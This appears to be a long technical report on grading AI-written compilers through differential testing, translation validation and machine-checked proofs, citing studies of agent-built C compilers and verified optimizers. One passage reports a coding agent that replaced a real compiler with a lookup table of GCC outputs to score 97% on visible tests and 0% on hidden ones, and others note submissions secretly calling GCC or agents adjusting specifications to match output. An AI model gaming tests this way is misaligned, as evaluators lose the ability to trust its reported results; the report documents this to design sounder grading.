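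The grader should compare the speed of the compiled code with that of code from a simple unoptimized compiler and from the best production compiler. The first comparison shows what the submission's optimizations achieve, and the second shows whether anyone would want to use the submission. Total running time gives the most weight to the longest-running programs, so the grader should also average the ratios for the individual programs. The test programs must stay private even though the compiler has a proof. A compiler that recognized published tests and inserted hand-optimized code for them would still be correct, but its speed on those tests would be misleading.

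The Solidus contest doesn't score compile time, so a submission could spend hours searching for the cheapest bytecode for every contract and still set the record. The grader should set a time limit for each program and measure how compile time grows with program length, since a compiler that is fast on short tests can be unusable on a large project.

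## Testing submissions without a proof and the parts a proof leaves out

Most AI-written compilers are Rust or C++ programs without a proof, like the C compiler from Carlini's agents. An executable formal semantics is still useful for grading them because it gives the right answer for any test program it can run. In differential testing, the grader runs each program in the semantics and through the submitted compiler, then compares the results. Differential testing is also the only check on the parts of a verified compiler that its theorem doesn't cover.

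### The procedure

1. Generate a program from a random seed that the submitter doesn't know.
2. Run it in the semantics with a limit on the number of steps. If it has undefined behaviour, discard it.
3. Compile it with the submission at every optimization level, and run the results on the same input with a time limit.
4. Compare the output and exit code with what the semantics allows.
5. Shrink each failing program. A reducer deletes a piece, checks that the program still fails, and repeats until every further deletion makes the failure disappear.
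6. Group the shrunken programs by cause, since one bug can make hundreds of programs fail.

| In the semantics | In the compiled code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined behaviour | Anything | Discard |
| One or more permitted results | One of them | Pass |
| One or more permitted results | A different result or a crash | Miscompilation |
| One or more permitted results | None, because the compiler rejected the program or crashed | Compile failure, counted separately |
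| A result | Still running at the time limit | Repeat with a longer limit |
| Out of steps | A result | Repeat with more steps |

The last row matters because a compiler can wrongly end a program that should run forever. Yang, Chen and colleagues found bugs like this with Csmith, their generator of random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). About 10% of Csmith's programs apparently never end, and a generator that produced only terminating programs would miss these bugs.

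### Why undefined programs have to go

Consider this C program:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
  int n = 32;
  printf("%d\n", 1 << n);
  return 0;
}
```

Shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places is undefined behaviour in C. Suppose a program shifts 1 left by 32 places and prints the result. One compiler may emit the x86 shift instruction, which uses only the last five bits of the shift count. Those bits are all zero, so the program prints 1. Another compiler may work out the shift during compilation, push the 1 out of the 32 bits, and print 0. Both compilers are correct, but a grader who compared their outputs without filtering out programs with undefined behaviour would report a bug in one of them.

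A compiler can even handle signed integer overflow inconsistently. According to Yang and colleagues, versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler from around 2011 evaluated `(x+1) > x` to 1 but evaluated the largest integer plus one to the smallest integer.

The filter must use the same definition of C as the task. CompCert's interpreter would keep a program with signed overflow and give the wrapped result as the expected output, so the K semantics is the better filter for a compiler that follows the C standard.

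Csmith avoids undefined behaviour as it generates a program. It tracks which pointers are valid, discards any new expression that would conflict with an earlier read or write, and wraps arithmetic in functions that check for overflow. The grader can also look for undefined behaviour with the run-time checkers in GCC and Clang. Wang and colleagues ran two of them, UBSan and ASan, on the 22,062 test records for their Lean port of CompCert, and the checkers flagged 580. Wang and colleagues warn that a program the checkers don't flag may still have undefined behaviour.

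Shrinking can bring undefined behaviour back. If the reducer deletes `= 0` from `int i = 0;`, the program may still print a wrong number, but now because it reads an uninitialized variable. Regehr (2026) gave such a program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a compiler bug to fix, and the repair was so bad that he threw it away. The reducer should therefore run the semantics after every deletion.

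A filter that is too strict hides real failures. If a semantics wrongly treated every program with a certain kind of loop as undefined, the grader would discard all the programs that test that loop. The grader should record how many programs the filter discards and why, and a person should check a sample of them.

### What a clean run is worth

Suppose the compiler fails on a fraction p of the programs that the generator produces. The probability that n independent programs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

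$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \implies p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.03%, or one program in 3,300. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean runs. If exactly one of n programs fails, the bound is about 4.7/n.

The bound applies only to programs drawn in the same way as the test programs. A generator that never produces floating-point numbers gives no information about floating-point code, however long it runs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that after Csmith seemed to have stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques still found many, because Csmith's biases kept it from testing some parts of the compilers.

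The runs must also be independent, because a thousand variants of one program are closer to one test than to a thousand. If the submitter fixes a bug, the count restarts at zero with new seeds, since the compiler has changed and its author has seen the old programs.

Repeated submissions weaken the bound too. A compiler that fails on 3/n of programs has about a 5% chance of passing n tests. If an AI submits twenty different compilers with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The grader should limit the number of attempts or increase n with each attempt.

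A clean run also means little if the harness couldn't have detected a failure. Wang and colleagues checked theirs by altering passes of the Lean compiler and comparing the resulting intermediate code with that of the original CompCert. They detected every altered pass they tried, though a weakened constant propagation (which replaces variables with known values) showed up in only 27 of 180 programs. A grader can similarly plant a few wrong-code bugs in a working compiler and measure how many programs it takes to find them.

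### Speed

Executable semantics are slow, as kcc's times on the torture tests showed, which limits n. At ten seconds per program, 10,000 programs take about 28 hours on one core, and three million take almost a year. Small programs help, but Yang and colleagues found the most bugs per day with programs of about 81 KB, which is large for a generated test.

The grader can save most of this time by using the semantics only to settle disagreements. For each program, the grader compares the submission's result with those of GCC and Clang, which takes a fraction of a second if the program is short. If all three agree, the submission passes that test. If they don't, the grader uses the semantics to determine whether the program has undefined behavior and, if not, which result is correct.

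This shortcut fails if all three compilers make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. But people wrote those compilers separately, whereas an AI may have learned from GCC's source code or developed its compiler by comparing it with GCC. The grader should therefore also run the semantics on a random sample of the programs on which the compilers agree. If a sample of 1,000 shows no conflict, then by the 3/n bound at most about 0.3% of the agreed results are wrong.

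WebAssembly has WasmRef-Isabelle, a verified interpreter fast enough to test submissions against. For C, the program generator YARPGen computes the value that each of its programs should print, so the grader doesn't need a second compiler or an interpreter.

### Random programs, real programs and conformance suites

| Source of tests | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | Rare combinations of features; any number of new tests | Only the features that the generator produces |
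| Real programs | Scale, libraries, code that users care about | Too slow for most semantics; may rely on undefined behaviour; failures are hard to locate |
| Conformance suites | Systematic coverage of the standard, including programs to reject | Small and public, so an AI can fit its code to them |

In 2011 Csmith didn't generate strings, dynamic memory, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion or function pointers. These features are common in real programs, so a grader who used only Csmith would learn little about how a compiler handles ordinary code. Regehr likewise argues in *Trust, But Verify* that nobody cares about random programs for their own sake, and that the real question is whether bugs affect the programs we care about.

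The weakness of public suites is a serious problem for grading AI submissions. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests and scored the results on hidden ones. On the C compiler task, a Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each input. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

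Code coverage does not show whether random testing is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues found that adding random programs to the existing test suites of GCC and LLVM hardly changed how much of the compilers' code the tests ran, even though the random programs had found bugs that those suites missed.

### The C compiler from Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's February 2026 compiler, Claude's C Compiler (CCC), shows how much the choice of tests matters. Carlini reports that building it took nearly 2,000 Claude Opus 4.6 sessions and cost just under $20,000. It compiles Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V, as well as FFmpeg, SQLite and the game Doom. Its 99% pass rate comes from test suites, including the torture tests, that the agents had used during development, so the figure doesn't predict the pass rate on new programs.

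The Linux kernel was hard to debug because any one of thousands of files might cause a failure. Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, as a reference, and a random selection with CCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it didn't, compiling some of those files with GCC instead narrowed the search. Some bugs appeared only when CCC compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for pairs. A grader can use the same method whenever a submission breaks a large program.

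CCC could not generate x86's 16-bit start-up code compactly enough for Linux, so it called GCC for that part, and Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker. A submission that secretly called GCC for everything would pass every comparison with GCC, so the grader should test on a machine that has no other compiler.

People who read the code were fairly positive. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM and Clang projects, was generally impressed. But random testing soon found many errors. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, cites a bug report in which the Claude C Compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen.

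Regehr then ran YARPGen himself, shrank each failing program and asked Codex to fix the bug. One of these programs divides the unsigned number 3357492005 by a 64-bit 3. The quotient is 1119164001, but a compiler that reads the same 32 bits as a signed number would divide −937475291 instead. Most of the bugs involved conversions between signed and unsigned numbers or between 32 and 64 bits. Regehr says they are the mistakes of someone who hasn't read the C standard closely, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

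After 11 repairs, Regehr's repaired copy of the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 YARPGen programs and none of about 200,000 Csmith programs. By the 3/n bound, its failure rate on each kind of program is now below about 0.0015%. No repair had targeted the Csmith programs, so the repairs carried over to programs that Codex had never seen. The 14 failures probably came from a few common bugs. Regehr expects more bugs in the parts of C that the two generators don't cover.

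CCC's main weakness is with invalid programs, which neither generator produces. Consider:

```c
struct s { int a; } x, y;
int main(void) { return x + y; }
```

The C standard requires a compiler to report errors such as adding two structures. Derek Jones's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026) found that CCC fails to detect many such errors, including arithmetic on structures and repeated declarations of the same name. Jones, who has worked on commercial compilers, suggests in *An LLM generated C compiler* (2026) that the cause is the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles.

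A correctness theorem wouldn't have caught this either, because it only restricts what the compiler does with meaningful programs, so the compiler may still accept meaningless ones. The grader needs pairs of test programs, one that breaks a single rule and a valid one that is as similar as possible, such as the program above with `x.a + y.a`. The valid program shows whether the compiler rejects too much. Shape of Code mentions a free collection of tests for the 80 clauses of the C standard that state such rules.

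Tests of correctness could not detect another fault. CCC contains code to eliminate repeated computations, but Jones looked at the machine code for a few examples and found the repeated computations still there. Carlini's own measurements also indicate that the optimizer is weak, since CCC's code with all optimizations on is slower than GCC's with all of them off.

Carlini reported that the compiler had 100,000 lines and passed 99% of the torture tests. Zhao and colleagues later reported 186,000 lines and a full pass, so they may have used a newer version.

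*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports on jcc, another C compiler written by agents. On 100 Csmith programs, the first version agreed with Clang on 61, miscompiled 6 and failed to compile 29 because of errors in register allocation. Repairs fixed all 6 miscompilations and 26 of the compile failures without breaking any of the 61, bringing the total to 93. That total is hard to interpret because the developers reused the same 100 programs after each repair. A fresh set, like Regehr's, would have shown whether the repairs generalize.

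### What lies outside the theorem

CompCert's theorem covers the steps from a typed syntax tree of the C program to a syntax tree of the assembly code. It leaves out the preprocessor, the parser, the step that works out types, the printer that writes the assembly file, the assembler and the linker. Proofs of other verified compilers cover different steps. CakeML's theorems cover parsing and the final bytes of machine code, but not the start-up code.

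Yang and colleagues tested CompCert along with ten other compilers. The first error they found was in this comparison, where `x` is unsigned:

```c
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC returned 0 for `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The correct result is 1, because the value of `1 && x` is a signed 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. An unsigned comparison gives 0 because it converts −1 to the largest unsigned number. This bug and five others were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. The CompCert developers responded by extending the verified part to include C's implicit conversions.

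Two more bugs came from the target semantics. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of stack, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. CompCert's definition of PowerPC didn't include this limit, so the proof was valid for an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the error was at least visible.

Csmith found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, where most optimizations are, though it found some there in every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, it had tested CompCert's development version for about six processor-years without finding a wrong result. This is strong evidence that the proofs work, although it covers only the features that Csmith generates.

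The Lean port of CompCert gave similar results fifteen years later. Wang and colleagues compared it with CompCert 3.17 and found 37 records with different results, none due to an error in the port. In 35 records, the test passed a structure by value to a function that GCC had compiled. CompCert and GCC put the structure in different places, so the function read data that the caller had never written. The programs worked when the same compiler built the caller and the function. A grader who tests only programs built entirely with the submitted compiler will miss this mismatch, and so will users until they link against a library from another compiler.

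Another record contained a variable named `__stringlit_1`. C reserves names of this form for the compiler, so the program has undefined behavior. CompCert 3.17 accepted it and silently produced wrong output, while the port rejected it.

The grader can test the target semantics directly against the processor. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) did this for Axon. The test generator writes a random sequence of 6 to 32 instructions. It runs the sequence in an executable version of the machine semantics, then prints, assembles and runs it on the real machine from the same starting state. Two-thirds of the constants come from a list of awkward values, such as the largest numbers and the neighbours of powers of two. If the final states differ, there is an error in the semantics or the printer. If the assembler rejects the file, the compiler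 may be able to produce an impossible instruction, as CompCert did.

Across all of Rinard's tests, most random inputs at first exposed either a defect or an optimization that Axon's own checker rejected. After an agent made a few repairs, new random inputs exposed no more of either. Rinard let the agent repair the machine semantics as well as the compiler. A grader should not let the agent change the semantics, and should make any corrections to it itself.

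The source semantics is harder to test, since no processor runs C directly, but it can be compared with a second version of the same semantics. Wang and colleagues ran 202 functions from both their Lean definitions and the Rocq originals on 37.4 million inputs and got identical results. For floating-point arithmetic, where the two versions use different definitions, this comparison is the only evidence that they agree.

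### What to test beside a proof

| Part | Tests |
|---|---|
| Preprocessor, parser and type conversions | A conformance suite, and random programs that mix signed and unsigned numbers of different sizes |
| Rejection of invalid programs | One invalid program for each rule of the language, each with a valid twin |
| Source semantics | Official tests, and a comparison with a second semantics |
| Target semantics | Random instruction sequences, in the semantics and on the processor |
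| Assembly printer and assembler | Very large stack frames, constants at the limits of their range, long functions, unusual variable names |
| Linker and calling conventions | Projects with some files from another compiler, including structures passed by value, functions with a variable number of arguments, and function pointers |
| Start-up code and libraries | Programs that read input, allocate memory and call the system's C library |
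| Translation from the proof assistant to an executable | Small programs, compiled both by the executable and by evaluating the compiler inside the proof assistant |
| The test harness | Known bugs, planted in a working compiler |

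## Checking one compiled program at a time

Testing covers only a sample of programs, and proving a compiler correct requires writing it in a proof assistant. Translation validation is a third option, in which a separate program, the validator, checks each output of the compiler. It takes the source program p and the compiled code a, and accepts only if it can show that a refines p. Nobody has to trust the compiler, so it can be a Rust program that an AI wrote.

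Trust moves to the validator, which is usually much smaller than the compiler. If its author writes it in a proof assistant, the frozen statement is that for all p and a,

$$\text{check}(p, a) = \text{true} \ \wedge\ p \text{ cannot go wrong} \implies \text{Beh}(a) \subseteq \text{Beh}(p)$$

The statement doesn't mention the compiler, so one proved validator can serve for every compiler between the same two languages.

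### What acceptance and rejection mean

A compiler proof covers every compilation, while a validator's acceptance of an output covers only one. That acceptance holds for every input to the compiled program, which no test can show, but the compiler may still miscompile the next program. Users therefore keep the guarantee only if they run the validator on every new build. If the grader validates 10,000 outputs and then releases the compiler without the validator, the result is a test score, and the 3/n bound applies to it.

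A validator may reject compiled code because the code is wrong, or because it is correct but the validator cannot prove it. A validator that rejects everything satisfies the frozen statement, so the grader needs an acceptance corpus here as well. A rejection should count as a compile failure until someone finds an input on which the source and compiled programs differ.

Existing validators reject a lot of code from mature compilers. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) summarizes several attempts. One checked GCC's output for seL4, a verified operating system kernel of 9,500 lines of C. At optimization level 1, only three functions failed, all with nested loops. At level 2, the validator accepted 145 of 225 functions. Another tool, Dynamo, compares unoptimized LLVM code with optimized x86 assembly and needs no help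 from the compiler. On the compression program bzip2, it accepted 64 of 72 procedures at level 1 and 54 at level 2.

The compiler can make the validator's job easier by producing a certificate, which is evidence of correctness for that run. The Plutus Tx compiler, which produces smart contracts for the Cardano blockchain, has a certifier that emits a Rocq proof relating the source to the compiled code through each intermediate step. The AI-written compiler Axon also uses certificates for its optimizations. But a certificate's format depends on the compiler's internals, so a grader cannot reuse one checker for every submission.

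### CompCert's validator for register allocation

Register allocation decides which variables go in the processor's few registers and which go on the stack. It translates a function from RTL, which allows unlimited variables, to LTL, a similar language with registers and stack slots instead of variables. CompCert once used an allocator with a correctness proof of 4,800 lines, according to Inria. It now uses an unproved allocator, whose output must pass a verified validator. The method comes from *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010).

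The validator takes three inputs: the RTL function, the LTL function, and a map from LTL instructions to the RTL instructions they came from. It first compares the structure of the two functions. Matching instructions must perform the same operation, and their successors must also match. The allocator may insert moves between registers and stack slots, and it may delete computations whose results the program never uses. In CompCert's current code (*Module Allocation*), the map is implicit because each RTL instruction corresponds to one LTL block that contains the same operation with only moves around it.

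The validator then checks that the right values reach each operation. It works backwards from the end of the function and keeps a set of equations such as `b = R2`, meaning that the variable `b` in the RTL code has the same value as register R2 in the LTL code at that point. Suppose that an instruction writes the variable x in RTL and the location ℓ in LTL, and that E is the set of equations that must hold after it. The validator takes three steps:

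1. It checks each equation x′ = ℓ′ in E for conflicts. Either the equation is exactly x = ℓ, or x′ is a different variable from x and ℓ′ shares no storage with ℓ. Otherwise the validator rejects the function.
2. It removes x = ℓ from E, because both sides have just received the same result.
3. It adds an equation for each argument, because the results are the same only if the arguments are.

In this example, a function has parameters `a` and `b`, and the calling convention puts `a` in R1, `b` in R2 and the returned value in R1. The table lists the four instructions from last to first, in the order the validator handles them.

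| | RTL | LTL | Equations that must hold before the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `return v` | `return` | v = R1 |
| 3 | `v = u * a` | `R1 = R3 * R1` | u = R3, a = R1 |
| 2 | `u = t + b` | `R3 = R3 + R2` | t = R3, b = R2, a = R1 |
| 1 | `t = a * a` | `R3 = R1 * R1` | a = R1, b = R2 |

At the start of the function, the validator checks the remaining equations against the calling convention. The convention guarantees both `a = R1` and `b = R2`, so the validator accepts.

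Now suppose that the allocator tries to manage with two registers and puts `t` and `u` in R2:

```
1  R2 = R1 * R1
2  R2 = R2 + R2
3  R1 = R2 * R1
4  return
```

The equations before instruction 2 are then `t = R2`, `b = R2` and `a = R1`. Instruction 1 writes `t` and R2, but the set still contains `b = R2` and `b` is a different variable from `t`, so the validator rejects the code. For a = 2 and b = 3, the source returns 14 and this code returns 16, because instruction 1 overwrites `b` before instruction 2 reads it.

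If the processor's addition can read the stack, the allocator can repair this by saving `b` in a stack slot S. It inserts the move `S = R2` at the start and changes instruction 2 to `R2 = R2 + S`. The equations before instruction 1 are now `a = R1` and `b = S`. Going backwards over the move, the validator replaces S with R2 and gets `b = R2`, which the convention guarantees.

The conflict check is harder on real machines because locations can overlap. On x86, the 32-bit register EAX is part of the 64-bit register RAX, so writing one changes the other. Real functions also have branches and loops, so the validator has to repeat the backward pass until the sets stop changing.

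The validator would wrongly reject an allocator that also replaced `a + a` with a left shift, because the operations would differ. But it doesn't restrict how the allocator chooses registers. An AI could therefore submit a new register allocator for CompCert without proving it correct, and the grader would measure how often the validator accepts its output and how fast the resulting code runs.

### Alive2 and LLVM

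LLVM, the compiler infrastructure behind Clang, has optimizations that rewrite programs in an intermediate language, LLVM IR. Alive2 checks such a rewrite by comparing a function before and after it. It translates both versions into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula, to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one does not allow. If no such input exists, the rewrite is a refinement. Otherwise, Alive2 reports the input as a counterexample.

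For example, LLVM missed an optimization for code that shifts the number 4 right by `x` places and keeps only the lowest bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so that bit is 1 exactly when `x` is 2, and the compiler can replace both operations with the comparison `x == 2`. If a submission used `x == 3` instead, the solver could return x = 2 as a counterexample.

Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a fixed bound. With a bound of eight, a rewrite that first goes wrong on the ninth iteration would pass. Alive2 has a built-in definition of LLVM IR, so the trusted base includes that definition, the translation into formulas and the solver. A grader should pin the version of Alive2, as with any other semantics, and should not count a timeout as an acceptance. Alive2 compares LLVM IR with LLVM IR, so it doesn't check a front end that translates C or a back end that emits machine code.

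Because Alive2 runs automatically, it can also judge a model's output during training. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to do the work of `instcombine`, the LLVM pass that simplifies short instruction sequences. The basic reward for an answer is

$$r = t\,(1 + a\,(1 + m)) + b$$

where t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 accepts the code, m is 1 if the code is identical to the output of `instcombine`, and b, between 0 and 1, measures textual similarity to that output. An identical answer scores 4, a different correct answer between 2 and 3, and a wrong answer in the right format between 1 and 2. Without the similarity score, a model that produces almost no correct code would have little to learn from. The last stage of training drops the incentive to copy `instcombine` and rewards faster code instead.

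Training raised the share of functions for which the model produced new, verified code from under 20% to 90%. For the rest, the system keeps the original code, so a model error may lose a speedup but does not make the program incorrect. The compiled programs ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`, and the model's code was better than `instcombine`'s in 20% of cases. Training against a checker could teach a model to exploit gaps in it, but short sequences without loops give it little opportunity to do so. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a similar system that asks the model to try again when Alive2 rejects its first attempt. That system kept the code correct but did not outperform Wyvern, an existing heuristic optimizer.

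A harder task is to write the optimization itself, which the compiler will then apply to programs the author has never seen. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, gave agents 19 tasks from LLVM's issue tracker. Each agent had to patch `instcombine` so that it performed an optimization it had missed. Xu and colleagues mutated the original tests into up to 1,000 new ones per task, checked every result with Alive2 and estimated its speed with a tool that predicts processor cycles. A patch was valid if no result was wrong or slower than the unoptimized code. They ran each agent three times per task:

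| Model | Runs with a valid patch | Runs that also matched the human patch's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 | 63% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 54% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 28% |

Across individual test cases, on a slightly different selection of tests, 97.0% to 98.5% of the models' results were valid, compared with 98.4% for the human patches. Averaging over test cases can therefore make the models' patches look as safe as human ones, even though a third or more of the models' patches fail at least one test case. The types of failure also differed. Of the 288 invalid human results, 287 were slower code and none was a wrong transformation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also produced no wrong transformations, but the other three models did on four to seven of the 19 tasks.

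The most common fault was an optimization that was correct but too narrow. In the shift example, a Codex patch handled powers of two such as 4 but missed constants such as 15, where the same idea gives `x < 4`. LLVM's tests were unreliable because they compare output as text. In one task, a patch failed them even though its output was correct and faster than the expected output. These models are all older than the one in the next study.

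### EquiVM: a proof for each contract

Automatic validators for EVM bytecode work best on small pieces of code. Forves, a checker proved correct in Rocq, compares two jump-free blocks of instructions. It runs both on symbolic inputs, simplifies the results using rules proved correct, and accepts the pair if the results match. It can check an optimization inside a block, but not a whole contract with loops and calls.

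Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou had AI agents write proofs for whole contracts. Their framework, EquiVM, compares a contract's bytecode with a model of the contract. The bytecode's behavior is defined by an extended version of Nethermind's EVMYulLean semantics for the Cancun rules. The model is written in Stele, a small language similar to Solidity with a formal semantics in Lean. The theorem requires that, for every call and starting state, the bytecode either runs out of gas or does what the model allows. A successful run must leave the same accounts and return the same data as a run of the model, and a reverted run must match a reverted run of the model. The bytecode must never underflow the stack or jump to a bad address.

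When one contract calls another, Stele uses the EVM semantics to run whatever code is at the called address, so the theorem covers calls to arbitrary contracts. A Stele model of the Curve pools with a single shared lock should therefore have exposed the Vyper bug, because the model would revert in some states where the bytecode would continue.

An agent first drafts the model with the help of a Solidity translator, tests it against the bytecode on random inputs, and then writes the proof. The agents proved 35 contracts without changing the source or the bytecode. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the work on the nine hardest, which they proved with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. "Inputs" are human prompts, including the one that started the session.

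| Contract | Time for the model | Inputs | Time for the proof | Inputs | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not measured | | 18 h 14 min | 2 | No |
| EAS | 4 h 08 min | 16 | 22 h 10 min | 2 | No |
| Attester | Not measured | | 6 h 09 min | 2 | No |
| Morpho Blue | 59 min | 1 | 14 h 11 min | 1 | No |
| Comet | 1 h 24 min | 5 | 25 h 40 min | 6 | Yes |
| Uniswap v3 pool | 5 h 12 min | 4 | 30 h 17 min | 1 | No |
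| Uniswap v4 PoolManager | 1 h 32 min | 2 | 27 h 09 min | 1 | Yes |
| LlamaLend vault | 1 h 02 min | 1 | 9 h 16 min | 1 | Yes |
| MetaMorpho | 2 h 35 min | 6 | 34 h 30 min | 5 | Yes |

The nine proofs took about 188 hours of agent time and 21 human inputs. The agents ran on two $200-a-month subscriptions, within one billing month. The other 26 contracts were smaller, and the agents proved them with earlier versions of the framework, without the same measurements.

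Some of the inputs were decisions a grader would want to make personally. The agent working on Comet reported that, given more gas than any block can supply, the bytecode reverts where the model succeeds, so the researchers added a gas limit to the theorem. Most of the extra conditions exclude only impossible runs like these, but one condition for PoolManager excludes a case that can occur, in which a call requests so many storage words that the length calculation wraps around and the contract returns a malformed array.

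Proofs also exposed an error in the EVM semantics. Two agents got stuck because a memory read of 264 bytes or more returned nothing, and could finish only after the researchers corrected the definition.

### Repairs and omissions in EquiVM

A validator can check a new build in seconds or hours, but an EquiVM proof covers one exact sequence of bytes and has to be repaired when the bytecode changes. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured how much work it took to repair the proof for Safe, a wallet contract whose first proof had taken 18 hours. Repairs after each of four source changes took between 39 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes, with one prompt each. The repair for a new optimizer setting took 28 minutes. The repair after switching to the Solidity compiler's other code generator took 11 hours and 14 prompts, because almost all of the bytecode was different.

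The relation ignores gas, events, refunds and the data returned with a revert. A token contract that logged no transfer events could therefore satisfy the theorem, although wallets rely on those events. Runtime code that always runs out of gas also satisfies the theorem's runtime part for any model, which is the same weakness as in CakeML's memory clause. A grader who reuses the relation should therefore also run ordinary transactions with realistic gas limits and compare the events.

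The proof-marking procedure would reject these proofs as they stand, because they use `native_decide` for computations on long byte arrays. Lean takes 4 to 46 minutes to check each finished proof.

A compiler theorem uses one source semantics for every program, but each EquiVM proof needs its own model of 74 to 1,884 lines. Only the EVM semantics, the definition of Stele and a library of lemmas can be reused for the next contract. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou note that a mistake in a model cannot make a false statement about the bytecode provable. But the model can still be the wrong standard for judging a compiler. If an agent adjusts the model until it matches the bytecode, the model may include a miscompilation, and the proof will still succeed.

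This nearly happened while the agents were preparing the models of EAS and MetaMorpho. They found a known bug in the Solidity compiler that left old data in storage when a contract replaced an array. The random tests had missed it. The researchers told the agents to keep the model and move to a compiler version without the bug. To grade a compiler this way, the grader has to write or approve each model from the source code and then freeze it.

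### The old program as the specification

An optimizer that stays within one language doesn't need a separate model, because the original program already defines the right behaviour. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a Lean function f and asked for a faster function f′ with a proof that f′ = f. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a benchmark measures the speed. The agent may see the benchmark's inputs, since storing their answers would not help it with the proof.

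The agents found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 functions. For a function that finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list, the agent replaced an exponential search with a table of partial results. Such gains were rare, and the median speedup was 1.117 times. Ye and colleagues also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, then optimize them. The 92 proved rewrites made 47 of 51 usage scenarios faster, and the average improvement across all 51 was 12%.

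The proofs show that the optimized Lean program equals the translated one, but differential testing is the only evidence that the translated program matches the original C program. Equality in Lean also doesn't cover input and output or calls to foreign code, which Ye and colleagues left out.

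## AI agents working under a semantics written by others

EquiVM's agents needed a new model for every contract. In two other 2026 projects, agents worked under language definitions that people had written years earlier for verified compilers. In one, an agent proved one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct. In the other, agents translated the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean, then tried to make both versions produce faster code.

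### A proof for one pass of CertiCoq

One of the early passes of CertiCoq, the compiler for Rocq programs, translates a program to administrative normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name. For example, `f (g x)` becomes

```
let r1 = g x in
let r2 = f r1 in
ret(r2)
```

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes the proof mentioned in the first section, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote in about 96 hours with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The proof covers a compiler pass that the compiler's developers had written but not proved correct. One of them had started a proof by hand and set it aside because it was too complex and time-consuming.

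Both languages were already defined when the agent started. The source is an untyped functional language with data constructors, pattern matching and recursive functions. It refers to variables by position, while the target uses names. Both have a big-step semantics with fuel. The agent also had a template, Paraskevopoulou and Grover's 2021 proof that a related pass is correct. That pass translates to continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function receives the rest of the computation as an extra argument.

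The theorem for whole programs is

$$e \Downarrow v \implies \exists\, v'.\ \text{anf}(e) \Downarrow v' \ \wedge\ v \approx v'$$

The theorem guarantees that if the source program evaluates to v, the compiled program evaluates to a corresponding value v′. Two data values correspond if they have the same constructor and their fields correspond. Any two functions correspond, so if the source program returns a function, the theorem guarantees only that the compiled program returns some function.

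The theorem follows from a more general one about code that runs as part of a larger program. The pass turns an expression e into a piece of code C that stores the value of e in a variable x. For any code k that may run afterwards, the general theorem requires

$$k \text{ with } x = v' \ \lesssim\ C \text{ followed by } k$$

where A ≲ B means that whenever A gives a result, B gives a related one. The relation has an index to handle functions: two functions are related at index n if, at every smaller index, related arguments give related results. Without the index the definition would be circular, since an untyped function can receive itself as an argument.

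For `let e1 in e2`, the pass produces C₁ followed by C₂, and the proof has two steps:

$$k \text{ with } x_1 = v_1',\, x_2 = v_2' \ \lesssim\ C_2;k \text{ with } x_1 = v_1' \ \lesssim\ C_1;C_2;k$$

The first step uses the induction assumption for `e2`, and the second uses the one for `e1` with `C₂; k` as the code that runs afterwards. The agent's first version of the theorem left out `k` and would have failed here for the same reason that the toy compiler's theorem fails if it covers only the empty stack. The agent corrected it after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the omission.

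### Endless programs and a weakened lemma

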